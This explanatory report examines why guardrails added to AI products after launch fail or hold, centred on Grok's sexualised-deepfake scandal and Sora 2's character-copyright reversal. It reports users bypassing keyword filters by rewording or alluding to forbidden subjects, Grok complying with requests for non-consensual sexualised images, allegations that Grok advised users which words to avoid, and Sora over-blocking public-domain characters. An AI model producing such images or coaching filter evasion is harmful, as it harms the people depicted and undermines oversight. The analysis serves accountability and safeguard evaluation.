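# Guardrails added to AI products after launch: why many fail and when they hold

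## What a guardrail is and what it means for one to hold

Companies often release a consumer AI product, usually a chatbot or an image or video generator, and add restrictions after a scandal over what people do with it. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop such a product from producing or enabling a given kind of output or use. Examples include a paragraph of instructions, a second program that inspects pictures, a minimum age, and a decision to switch a feature off. These measures have little in common technically. A company can change some of them overnight and others only over months, and each leaves some part of the product unchanged.

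### Where a restriction can sit

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image product to show her in underwear. How the product responds depends partly on what happened long before the user opened the app.

Before training starts, a developer can remove material from the text or pictures that the model will learn from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for ChatGPT's image generator, describes using automated classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of removal by training several language models from scratch, some of them without the documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the data. These filtered models resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers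 add after the main training tend to fail within several hundred. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the conversation, much as an image generator might use an uploaded photograph. Changing the data after launch also means building a new model, which *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents after release, describes as a process of months.

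Developers then train the model further on how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, have it produce its own answers, score those with several reward signals, and adjust the model toward the answers that score well. Retraining after launch repeats some of this work to change how the model responds, so that it declines to undress the colleague. This takes weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind in about a year to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model. Retraining leaves the underlying ability largely in place. *Deployment Corrections* notes that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability, so an unusual wording can sometimes bring those outputs back.

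A rollback returns all users to an earlier version of the model, and it is far quicker because that version already exists. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took around 24 hours. But a rollback undoes only what the update did, and any faults in the older version come back.

When a request arrives, the product may apply an access restriction, which is a rule about who may use a feature, such as a paywall, an age limit or a regional block. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) explains that the company opened its video generator Sora 2 to invited users first. A company can impose such a rule at once, but it can only target groups of users it can tell apart. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to keep two new models from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality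 in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. An access restriction does not change what the product can make for the people it lets in.

The request next joins the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. One of them might forbid sexualised pictures of real people. Staff can rewrite a prompt in hours. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt late on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday. Mistaken edits can reach users just as quickly. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally added outdated instructions to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes one of them, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI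 disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

A new prompt doesn't change the model, and the model may not follow it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found such failures even when no user was trying to cause them. Models also did significantly worse on its handwritten test cases when the prompt included a list of banned words, so a company that answers each complaint by adding another line may make its prompt harder for the model to follow.

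A filter is a separate program, often a trained classifier, that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them, leaving the main model unchanged. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model would first compare the request about the colleague with OpenAI's policies. If the request passed, a second model, which can reason about both text and pictures, would check everything that goes into the generator, including the uploaded photograph, and then check the finished picture before the user sees it.

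A guardrail can send a flagged conversation to a different model instead of refusing to answer. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic suspended in June, returned with filters that send flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a router that would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently.

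Filters change more slowly than prompts and usually faster than the main model. Anthropic trained a new filter to block a reported bypass of Fable 5 within the eighteen days of the government's order. It took "several weeks" to rewrite the rules of its biology filter and retrain it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Small corrections can be quicker. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filter sent the question to a weaker model, but it was getting a normal answer by the time the newsletter published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic also replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one in the week of the launch. In a statement that Simon Willison (2026) posted on his weblog, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard to ship quickly, because users can probe a visible one, so it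 takes longer to get right.

The model behind a filter keeps all its abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model. Anthropic releases Mythos 5 only to selected partners, but it offers Fable 5 to the general public because Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

Finally, the company can withdraw the feature or the whole model, temporarily or permanently. This can be very fast. O'Brien, Ee and Williams report that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. Once a feature is gone, nothing harmful can get through it, but users also lose its legitimate uses. Withdrawal also does not remove pictures that users have already saved or models they have downloaded.

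Companies rarely rely on one of these measures alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. This is sensible engineering, but it makes any particular fix harder to judge. If a company edits the prompt, tightens a filter and adds a paywall in the same fortnight, outsiders can seldom tell which change worked.

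### Timing and type

A pre-release guardrail is in force on the day the public first gets a feature. A retrofitted guardrail is one that a company adds or substantially tightens after the public already has the feature. These definitions concern only timing, so either kind can be built into the model or applied as a filter outside it.

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with its filters already in place, including a biology filter so broad that it blocked almost every question in the field. By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained GPT-5 after its release, with help from more than 170 clinicians over several months. On OpenAI's own test of difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% for the August version to 92% for its October replacement. This guardrail is a retrofit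 within the model itself. A single product can have both pre-release and retrofitted guardrails. Fable 5 launched with a cybersecurity filter and returned on 1 July with a stricter one, which was a retrofit.

The date a guardrail was added and its type need to be kept apart when interpreting the best-documented scandal of this kind. In December 2025, users of the social network X began using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated under the country's privacy law and concluded, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), that robust safeguards before launch could likely have prevented the harm. The Commissioner also faulted the companies for dealing with misuse retroactively. Yet xAI told the investigation that it had filters on requests and outputs before the scandal, including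 classifiers that looked for words such as "child". The Commissioner judged those safeguards insufficient. The finding therefore compares the weak safeguards xAI had with stronger ones it lacked, which makes it evidence about strength at least as much as about timing.

Even a good guardrail added after launch does nothing about the harm done before then. According to the Commissioner, xAI and X took more than ten days after learning of the problem to introduce their main technical measures.

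The distinction between the two kinds also becomes less clear over time. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, warns that safeguards robust enough at release can become inadequate as people find new jailbreaks (techniques for getting round them), and it recommends regular reassessment. A well-maintained pre-release guardrail will therefore change over the years, and whether a change is "substantial" enough to count as a retrofit is sometimes a judgement call.

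### The three-part test

A guardrail holds if, six months after it is added, it is still in force, outside tests find a low leak rate, and the company has not had to loosen it because of false refusals. The definition requires six months because a restriction can look convincing in the week of a scandal and lapse once attention moves on.

The leak rate is the share of requests a guardrail should block that get through, and it depends on which requests are counted. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures, and the main model's safeguards let an unsafe picture through for 1.09% of them. But 77% of the prompts led to a harmless picture without anything being blocked. Among the rest, where the system either blocked something or showed something unsafe, the unsafe share was nearly 5%. Both figures come from OpenAI, whereas the test for whether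 a guardrail holds requires outside evaluation. The AI Security Institute likewise recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

What counts as a low leak rate depends on the harm. A rate of one in a hundred attempts is a nuisance for gory pictures but would be a disaster for sexual images of children. It also depends on how many users are adversarial, meaning that they know a request is forbidden and keep trying to get it fulfilled. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

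A false refusal occurs when a guardrail blocks a legitimate request. Companies can usually reduce leaks by accepting more false refusals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports this tradeoff for an earlier image generator. With filters alone, 4.5% of the unsafe test requests produced a forbidden picture, and the system refused 5.9% of the acceptable ones. When the chat model could also refuse, leaks fell to 2.9% and false refusals rose to 14.4%. The balance also varies by subject. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards missed 0.3% of unsafe material on self-harm and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless material on that subject, while for violence and gore they missed 4.9% and wrongly blocked 3%.

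These percentages understate how much a filter annoys users, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand is forbidden, and a filter correctly classifies 99% of forbidden requests and 99% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 forbidden ones and 9,990 legitimate ones. With about ten wrongly blocked requests for every correctly blocked one, the company has a strong commercial reason to loosen the filter, even though its leak rate of 1% looks excellent.

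A guardrail can stay in force and block nearly all the misuse it targets, yet still not hold. In an invented example, a photo-editing app meets a scandal over altered pictures of children, and its maker adds a filter that blocks every edit to a photograph with a child in it. Parents find that they cannot brighten a birthday picture and cancel their subscriptions, so in the fifth month the company exempts changes of colour and lighting. At six months the filter is still running, and outside testers who send a thousand requests for sexualised edits get only four through. But the original guardrail did not hold, because false refusals forced the company to loosen it. The narrower filter may well be better, and it is judged over a new six-month period.

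Real cases can be harder to classify. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026 because it caught too many harmless questions. In the company's testing, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had expected users' frustration and chose the broad filter to release the model sooner, so it is perhaps too strong to say that it was forced to make the change. Still, on a strict reading the original filter did not hold, because it was replaced less than two months after its public release.

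Late fixes that work quietly rarely make the news. The well-known cases therefore overstate how often retrofitted guardrails fail.

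## Grok's image editor: filters and a paywall added during a scandal

The public had been able to edit photographs with Grok for about eight months before the scandal of December 2025. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reconstructed this history from public sources and written answers from xAI and X Corp., which runs X.

Grok first produced images in August 2024, using another company's model, and xAI switched to its own model that December. In March 2025 xAI extended image generation to the @Grok account, which replies to people in public threads on X. About a month later, users could also ask the account to edit existing pictures. In July xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. This is useful for ordinary photo editing, but it also makes a fake nude of a real person more convincing.

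Grok Imagine had a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. On 14 August 2025 a coalition of American consumer, privacy and children's groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the country's attorneys general to investigate it over non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of people who have not agreed to them (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). At the time, the feature was part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

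In December xAI made it much easier to edit a stranger's photograph and show the altered copy to that person's followers. The model was already five months old, and the editing function was older still. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then post the result on X. Users could also reply to somebody's photograph, tag @Grok and describe the change they wanted, and the account would post the new picture in the same thread.

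Both companies told the Commissioner that they knew about the misuse by 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. X Corp. started its crisis protocol, and both companies began searching X for similar pictures. On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked the @Grok account from fulfilling requests for sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake pictures) of identifiable people. The same day, working with X Corp., it limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. By the end of the month two countries had announced temporary bans, and British and European regulators were investigating.

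### The safeguards that were already there

Grok had filters throughout. Besides the keyword classifiers that xAI described to the Commissioner, it had checks on finished pictures, content moderation, and lists of known abuse images from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and others. These lists contain digital fingerprints that can identify copies of known pictures, so they are of little use against a picture that a model has just made.

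Keyword filters have a different weakness, which is that they catch only requests that name the forbidden thing. Users of @Grok soon found innocent-sounding words that produced the same pictures. The companies called these users "adversarial users". Rewording should be less effective against a check on the finished picture, because the picture looks much the same whatever words produced it. But this particular harm is hard to detect from the output alone, because a picture of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday photo, an invented person or a fake of somebody's colleague. To tell them apart, a program has to compare the output with the uploaded photograph and the user's request. In its reply to the Commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI said it had begun developing and testing a more sophisticated system that would take the context of a request into account.

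Grok's standing instructions may have made things worse. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that, according to Virginia's lawsuit against the companies, the published prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. If this is right, the product checked for words like "child" while also instructing the model to read similar words generously.

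Neither company had expected misuse on this scale. X Corp. had written a privacy impact assessment for the older image model and did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. In its own assessment, xAI acknowledged that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. One safeguard limited how many requests people could send without logging in. xAI reasoned that bad actors would then have to use accounts it could ban. Most of the later concerns were about @Grok, which people use from their X accounts, so the limit had no effect there.

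xAI had not assessed the @Grok account separately. It told the Commissioner that the account processed no new data and was only another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner replied that @Grok needed its own assessment because everybody with access to a thread can see the pictures it posts there. This seems right. A picture that would have stayed on one person's phone could now humiliate its subject in public and show other users what the tool would do. xAI's assessment also dealt with a few bad actors, and did not consider that a large number of users might try the same thing at once.

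### How many pictures

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok generated between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit used AI-assisted analysis to class 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up, this gives about three million sexualised pictures, including an estimated 23,000 that appeared to show children.

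With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, or 41% of the 4.4 million pictures posted over nine days. The Center's estimate also included men and children.

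A third count is closer to the newspaper's. The European non-profit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 pictures that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of the pictures contained people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people presented as women. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43% of the pictures showed women in minimal attire. "Minimal attire" is not the same as "sexualised", and the two counts cover different dates, but the similar results from two groups working separately are reassuring.

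The estimate for children is less certain. 23,000 out of 4.6 million is one picture in 200, so the estimate rests on only about a hundred pictures in the sample and on judgements of how old people look. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its pictures showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the Center's share. But it included pictures that were not sexualised, and it used Google's Gemini model to judge ages.

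The researchers counted the pictures Grok made but not the requests it refused, so none of these figures is a leak rate. The pictures also can't show whether the people in them agreed, so the totals could include swimsuit pictures that women requested of themselves. The Commissioner took no position on the exact volume. Still, even the lowest estimate is very hard to reconcile with a risk assessment that expected this to happen periodically.

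### What the blocks changed

The share of pictures from Grok's public account, @Grok, that showed people in minimal attire fell quickly, to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). American attorneys general who wrote to xAI that month also acknowledged that its measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images", in the words of the North Carolina Department of Justice.

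It is harder to say which measure caused the fall, because xAI started blocking requests on the same day that it limited the account's image generation to paying users. The block or the paywall may have stopped some users who wanted sexualised pictures, and others may have given up or moved to the app once the scandal broke. The paywall and users leaving would have lowered the share however well the filter worked. The timing suggests that most of the fall came before 14 January, when X announced its main restrictions.

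Reuters tested the chatbot more directly, and the results were much worse. Nine of its reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts.

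The second batch is the better test of the new safeguards, because some attempts in the first may have come before the block took full effect. The safeguards failed about two-thirds of the time in the second batch. The drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance, since batches this small would show a difference that large about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. When Grok did not comply, the reporters often couldn't tell why. Sometimes it gave no answer or a generic error, or it produced pictures of different people who appeared to be invented. Only seven responses described the request as inappropriate.

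The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This is the strongest evidence that the result was not simply a limit of the technology. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok handled those requests. Nine people working for one news agency are also not a random sample of users.

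### Three versions of one product

AI Forensics found a steep fall, while Reuters found that most requests still worked. Both can be right because they examined different versions of Grok and measured different things. The table lists the differences that xAI and X Corp. described to the Commissioner.

| Version of Grok | Who can see a new picture | Block on sexualised deepfakes | Limits on users who do not pay |
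|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Everyone with access to the thread | From 8 January 2026 | No image generation from 8 January 2026 |
| Chatbot inside X | The user, and anyone with the link | From 14 January 2026 | None listed |
| Standalone app and website | The user, and anyone with the link | From 14 January 2026 | No generation in the Imagine tab and a cap in the chat tab, both reported in the June 2026 findings |

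Publicity is one reason for the gap. The account's pictures appeared in public threads, where journalists, regulators and the people pictured could see them. The scandal was mainly about those pictures, and xAI restricted the account first. Pictures made in the chatbot or the app weren't publicly visible unless somebody shared a link. They were also harder for xAI to count. When the Commissioner asked for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes, X Corp. replied that it had removed 126 posts from X after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar breakdown for the standalone version.

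X and xAI also described the new rules differently. On 14 January X's safety team announced measures that stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). For Grok users in general, X promised only to "geoblock" pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such pictures are illegal, SpaceDaily reported, and it was not immediately clear which places those were. Yet xAI told the Commissioner that it had applied the same preventive measures to all three versions and all users on 14 January.

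Reuters's second batch is hard to reconcile with what xAI told the Commissioner, unless xAI meant something more explicit by a "sexualised deepfake" than a colleague in a bikini. It fits the public announcement better. In that case, xAI had chosen to allow some of the 29 pictures wherever the law did not forbid them. This makes no difference to the colleague, but it changes the remedy, because a better classifier would not block pictures that the company's rule allows.

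AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that Grok's standalone website and app could already produce images far more explicit than those on X. Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* reported that the group then examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This second finding is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because Musk had written on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults when users switched adult content on, so many of the pictures may have been within the rules. The sample was also probably not typical if the researchers could see only conversations that users had shared. More importantly, they found that people could get round the limits on X by going directly to the website or to Grok Imagine.

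### "Approximately half"

In March 2026 X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. Neither company gave the investigation any other figure for the effect of the new safeguards, and the Commissioner found this one uninformative. X Corp. did not say what total it had halved, so nobody could work out how many sexualised deepfakes Grok was still producing. If the starting point was close to the Center's figure of three million in eleven days, half would still be about 1.5 million over the same period. The figure also left out the standalone version of Grok, for which xAI supplied no measurements.

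A count of violations also depends on how hard the company looks for them and what it classes as a violation. X Corp. had changed both in January by revising its policies and retraining its safety staff, so the halving could understate or overstate the improvement. It is also a much smaller change than the one AI Forensics measured on the public account, and without the underlying numbers there is no way to find out why. X Corp. nevertheless wrote in the updated privacy assessment of March 2026 that the incident was evidence of how effective its response protocol was. The Commissioner disagreed because X Corp. had taken more than ten days to introduce the main measures.

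In the findings of 11 June 2026, the Commissioner recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying that suspension was not warranted because they had introduced further measures. These included better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, better recognition of pictures of minors, and the limits on non-paying users of the standalone version.

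Nobody knew whether the safeguards worked. The Commissioner wanted the feature switched off until the companies had shown that they did, but the companies wanted to keep it running while they made improvements. The Commissioner accepted that the new layers were encouraging but pointed out that the companies described them in the future tense, saying they "will improve" detection or aim to improve prevention over time. The complaint remained unresolved. The companies did agree to the other recommendations, including an annual audit by an independent third party with statistics on how well the safeguards work, and they promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence. The audit could provide the first leak rate in this case measured by an outsider with access to the system.

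### Six months and after

The extended block reached six months in mid-July 2026. The closest outside evidence to that date is from June, when journalists still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a Grok Imagine video, shared on X, of Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. St. Clair had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes. Some of the material found online could be old, so it is weaker evidence than getting the tool to make more. The June checks also make the comparison with competitors less clear. Gemini had refused every request from Reuters in January, but in June it rejected one request and then generated an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

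The most recent evidence comes from the first lawsuits by American states over Grok, which Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November 2026. The defendants include X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports that investigators in the Virginia attorney general's office found Grok's image moderation inconsistent. They also found that the chatbot would advise users to get round it by avoiding the words that triggered it. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) dates the inconsistent results to shortly before Virginia filed. These are one side's allegations, which no court has ruled on, and they don't include a count of attempts like the one Reuters gave. If they are accurate,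 a keyword weakness of the kind that users exploited in December 2025 was still there almost eleven months later.

On this evidence, the block did not hold for the chatbot and the app. It was still in force, and xAI had tightened it, but no outside test had found a low leak rate. The public account did better, but the good measurement there comes from the first week after its block, which is far too early to show whether that block held. Neither Reuters nor AI Forensics measured false refusals, so the number of harmless edits the filters stopped is unknown. xAI's changes between January and June were large enough to count as new retrofits, so the safeguards Virginia's investigators encountered in the autumn were not the ones Reuters had tested.

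Both states are suing under consumer protection law, so what the companies said about their guardrails is part of the case. Virginia argues that X's statements in January were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the pictures through the standalone app and website. The tests had found the same gap between versions. Oregon goes further and argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful regardless of what the companies said about it.

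Virginia also condemns the paywall, which it says did not stop the pictures and "simply made that generation profitable", as OPB quotes the lawsuit. This is a little unfair for the @Grok account, since xAI began blocking requests there on the same day. A paywall also reduces the number of people who can misuse a tool on a whim, and subscribers are usually easier to identify than people with free accounts. But it doesn't limit what subscribers can make, and in January it covered only one of the three versions.

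According to other figures in the Oregon complaint, reported by Silverman, xAI and X Corp. sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American national tip line in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of poor safeguards. That may partly explain it, but the companies had also started searching for such material on 28 December, and more searching leads to more reports. A more damaging figure is that nearly 30% of the sexualised pictures of children identified by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later, and blocking new requests could not have removed them.

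### The company's reply

SpaceX has responded to the lawsuits by blaming users. In a statement issued on the day of the filings and quoted by Silverman, the company said that the people behind these pictures had knowingly broken its rules and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that classifiers screen every request before Grok generates a picture and check every picture afterwards, and that it keeps adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics. It also bans accounts, reports people to the police, and is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

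This is partly right. Users did reword their requests to get past the filters, and the Virginia lawsuit itself describes people openly trading ways to do it. A fairly small group may also have done much of the damage. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* analysed data from X for 7 January 2026 and found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. It recovered full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. Banning or prosecuting such users could reduce the volume of abuse considerably, even with an imperfect filter.

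But the reply doesn't explain Reuters' results. The reporters got their pictures without disguising their requests, even though they told Grok that the subject had not consented and sometimes that the person was a victim of abuse. The Virginia investigators' finding, if it is correct, weakens the argument further, because a user who can ask the chatbot which words to avoid does not need to work aggressively to get around the filter.

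The companies had made a legal version of the same argument in Canada, saying that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner rejected it because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The behaviour of other image generators also counts against the argument. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale", and credits basic safeguards such as filtering requests before generation. However, abuse of these products is also harder to see, because neither posts its pictures in the replies under a stranger's photograph.

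## Sora 2: one rule set before launch and another reversed within days

Unlike ChatGPT, OpenAI's video app Sora had a public feed. It launched on 30 September 2025 with a new model, Sora 2, which could turn a line of text into a ten-second video with sound. The launch rules barred users from showing living people without their consent, but let them show SpongeBob or Pikachu doing almost anything unless the character's owner had objected. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get to decide beforehand whether their characters could be used, so the guardrail for characters, unlike the one for faces, was added after launch.

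### The rules on the first day

The rule on faces depended on a feature OpenAI called a cameo. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their faces and followed instructions to prove who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They could keep the cameo to themselves, share it with friends or open it to everybody. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that they could see and delete any video containing their cameo, including other people's drafts.

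OpenAI did not allow videos of anybody else. In the safety document for Sora 2, it listed three blocks: on text requests for public figures, on uploaded photographs that showed a photorealistic person, and on all uploaded videos. The ban on photographs was crude, but it blocked the method that Grok's users would use three months later, because OpenAI did not allow users to upload a picture of, for example, a colleague.

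*OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reported that OpenAI allowed all characters by default unless their owners opted out. OpenAI would not accept one request covering all of a studio's works, and it expected owners to report the particular violations they found. From the start, the company blocked imitations of living artists' styles and of existing music, but it chose to leave characters open. The safety document's list of subjects that outside testers attacked before launch includes likenesses but not characters. The document's table of blocking rates has no row for characters, or for public figures as such.

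Neither of OpenAI's launch documents mentions the dead. In practice, users could make videos of them and did so in large numbers.

### From opt-out to opt-in

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes the feed in the first days. Within moments of opening the app, the reporter saw Pikachu stealing from a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler.

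Altman announced the change in a blog post, *Sora update #1*, on Friday 3 October. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) confirms the date. Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid all use. He also offered a share of revenue to owners who allowed their characters to be used, and warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

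The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, didn't complain publicly until the Monday after the reversal, though Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presents the reversal as a response to the association. Altman wrote that he had already heard from many copyright owners, so private pressure may have been enough. The legal risk was also clear. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was opening itself up to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

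OpenAI enforced the new rule by refusing requests. About a week after launch, users who asked for a well-known character got a message about "similarity to third-party content". By 7 October, the version for outside developers also rejected copyrighted characters, according to Flora's customer notice, *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025). According to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, OpenAI said it would also block well-known characters on the public feed and take down existing videos that broke the policy.

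Sora 2 blocked much more than other companies' property. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reports that it refused requests for Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, and for Winnie the Pooh. Both are in the public domain in the United States. It also refused to show Dracula hanging out in Paris, although Bram Stoker's novel dates from 1897. Users said they were struggling to generate anything.

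Many users were furious. One wrote on Reddit that copyrighted material had been "the only reason this app was so fun", and another blamed "moral policing and leftist ideology". Some of this anger was not about false refusals, since a user who is upset that Sora won't generate Pikachu is complaining about a block that worked. None of these reports counted the two kinds of complaint separately, so they give no rate of false refusals.

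Later in October, OpenAI added a way to turn pets and objects into reusable characters. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reports that the company included Dracula and Frankenstein as seasonal examples. This gave users an approved version of Dracula, but it isn't evidence that the filter had become any better at recognising characters in the public domain.

Real infringement still got through. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that Sora 2 refused when a reporter asked for a Nintendo game and an American cartoon series by name, but produced recognisable versions of both when the reporter alluded to them. The cartoon clip looked and sounded as if it came from the show. The reporter made too few attempts to show how often such requests succeed, but they required no technical skill.

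### Why the filter blocked Dracula and missed Nintendo

A video model learns from many examples to associate a character with its clothes, voice, setting and companions as well as its name. A description of any of these can be enough to produce the character. A filter that looks for names in the request misses such descriptions, as Grok's keyword filters did. 404 Media calls keyword filtering the simplest and cheapest method, but how OpenAI filtered characters is unknown. The company did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

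Checks on the finished video depend less on wording, and OpenAI already scanned video frames, speech transcripts and scene descriptions at launch for content such as sex and violence. To catch characters, though, a filter has to measure resemblance, and someone has to decide how similar is too similar. A strict limit blocks any vampire in a cape, while a loose one allows a near copy of a cartoon family.

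Every filter must trade off missed violations against false refusals, but a copyright filter would make mistakes even if it measured resemblance perfectly. The 1926 book *Winnie-the-Pooh* is out of copyright in the United States, while Disney's later film version of the bear is not. A lawful video of Pooh may look more like Disney's bear than an unlawful video of another character looks like the original. The user may also have a licence or be making a parody, and a filter can't determine any of this from the frames.

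The model's training can also cause false refusals. Suppose a user asks for a bear who loves honey, thinking of the drawings in the 1926 book. If the training data contained far more of Disney's version, the model will probably produce something close to that. Blocking the video would then be correct, even though the user asked for nothing forbidden.

404 Media argues that the only real solution is to remove the characters from the training data and retrain the model, and that OpenAI probably couldn't do this because such material is what makes Sora work. The first claim is reasonable and fits what *Deep Ignorance* found for language models, but the second goes beyond the evidence. A model trained without SpongeBob would be worse at generating him, and perhaps at cartoons in general, but the article doesn't show that it couldn't make videos. Retraining would also have taken too long for OpenAI,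 which wanted a fix within days.

### Leaks in the consent rule
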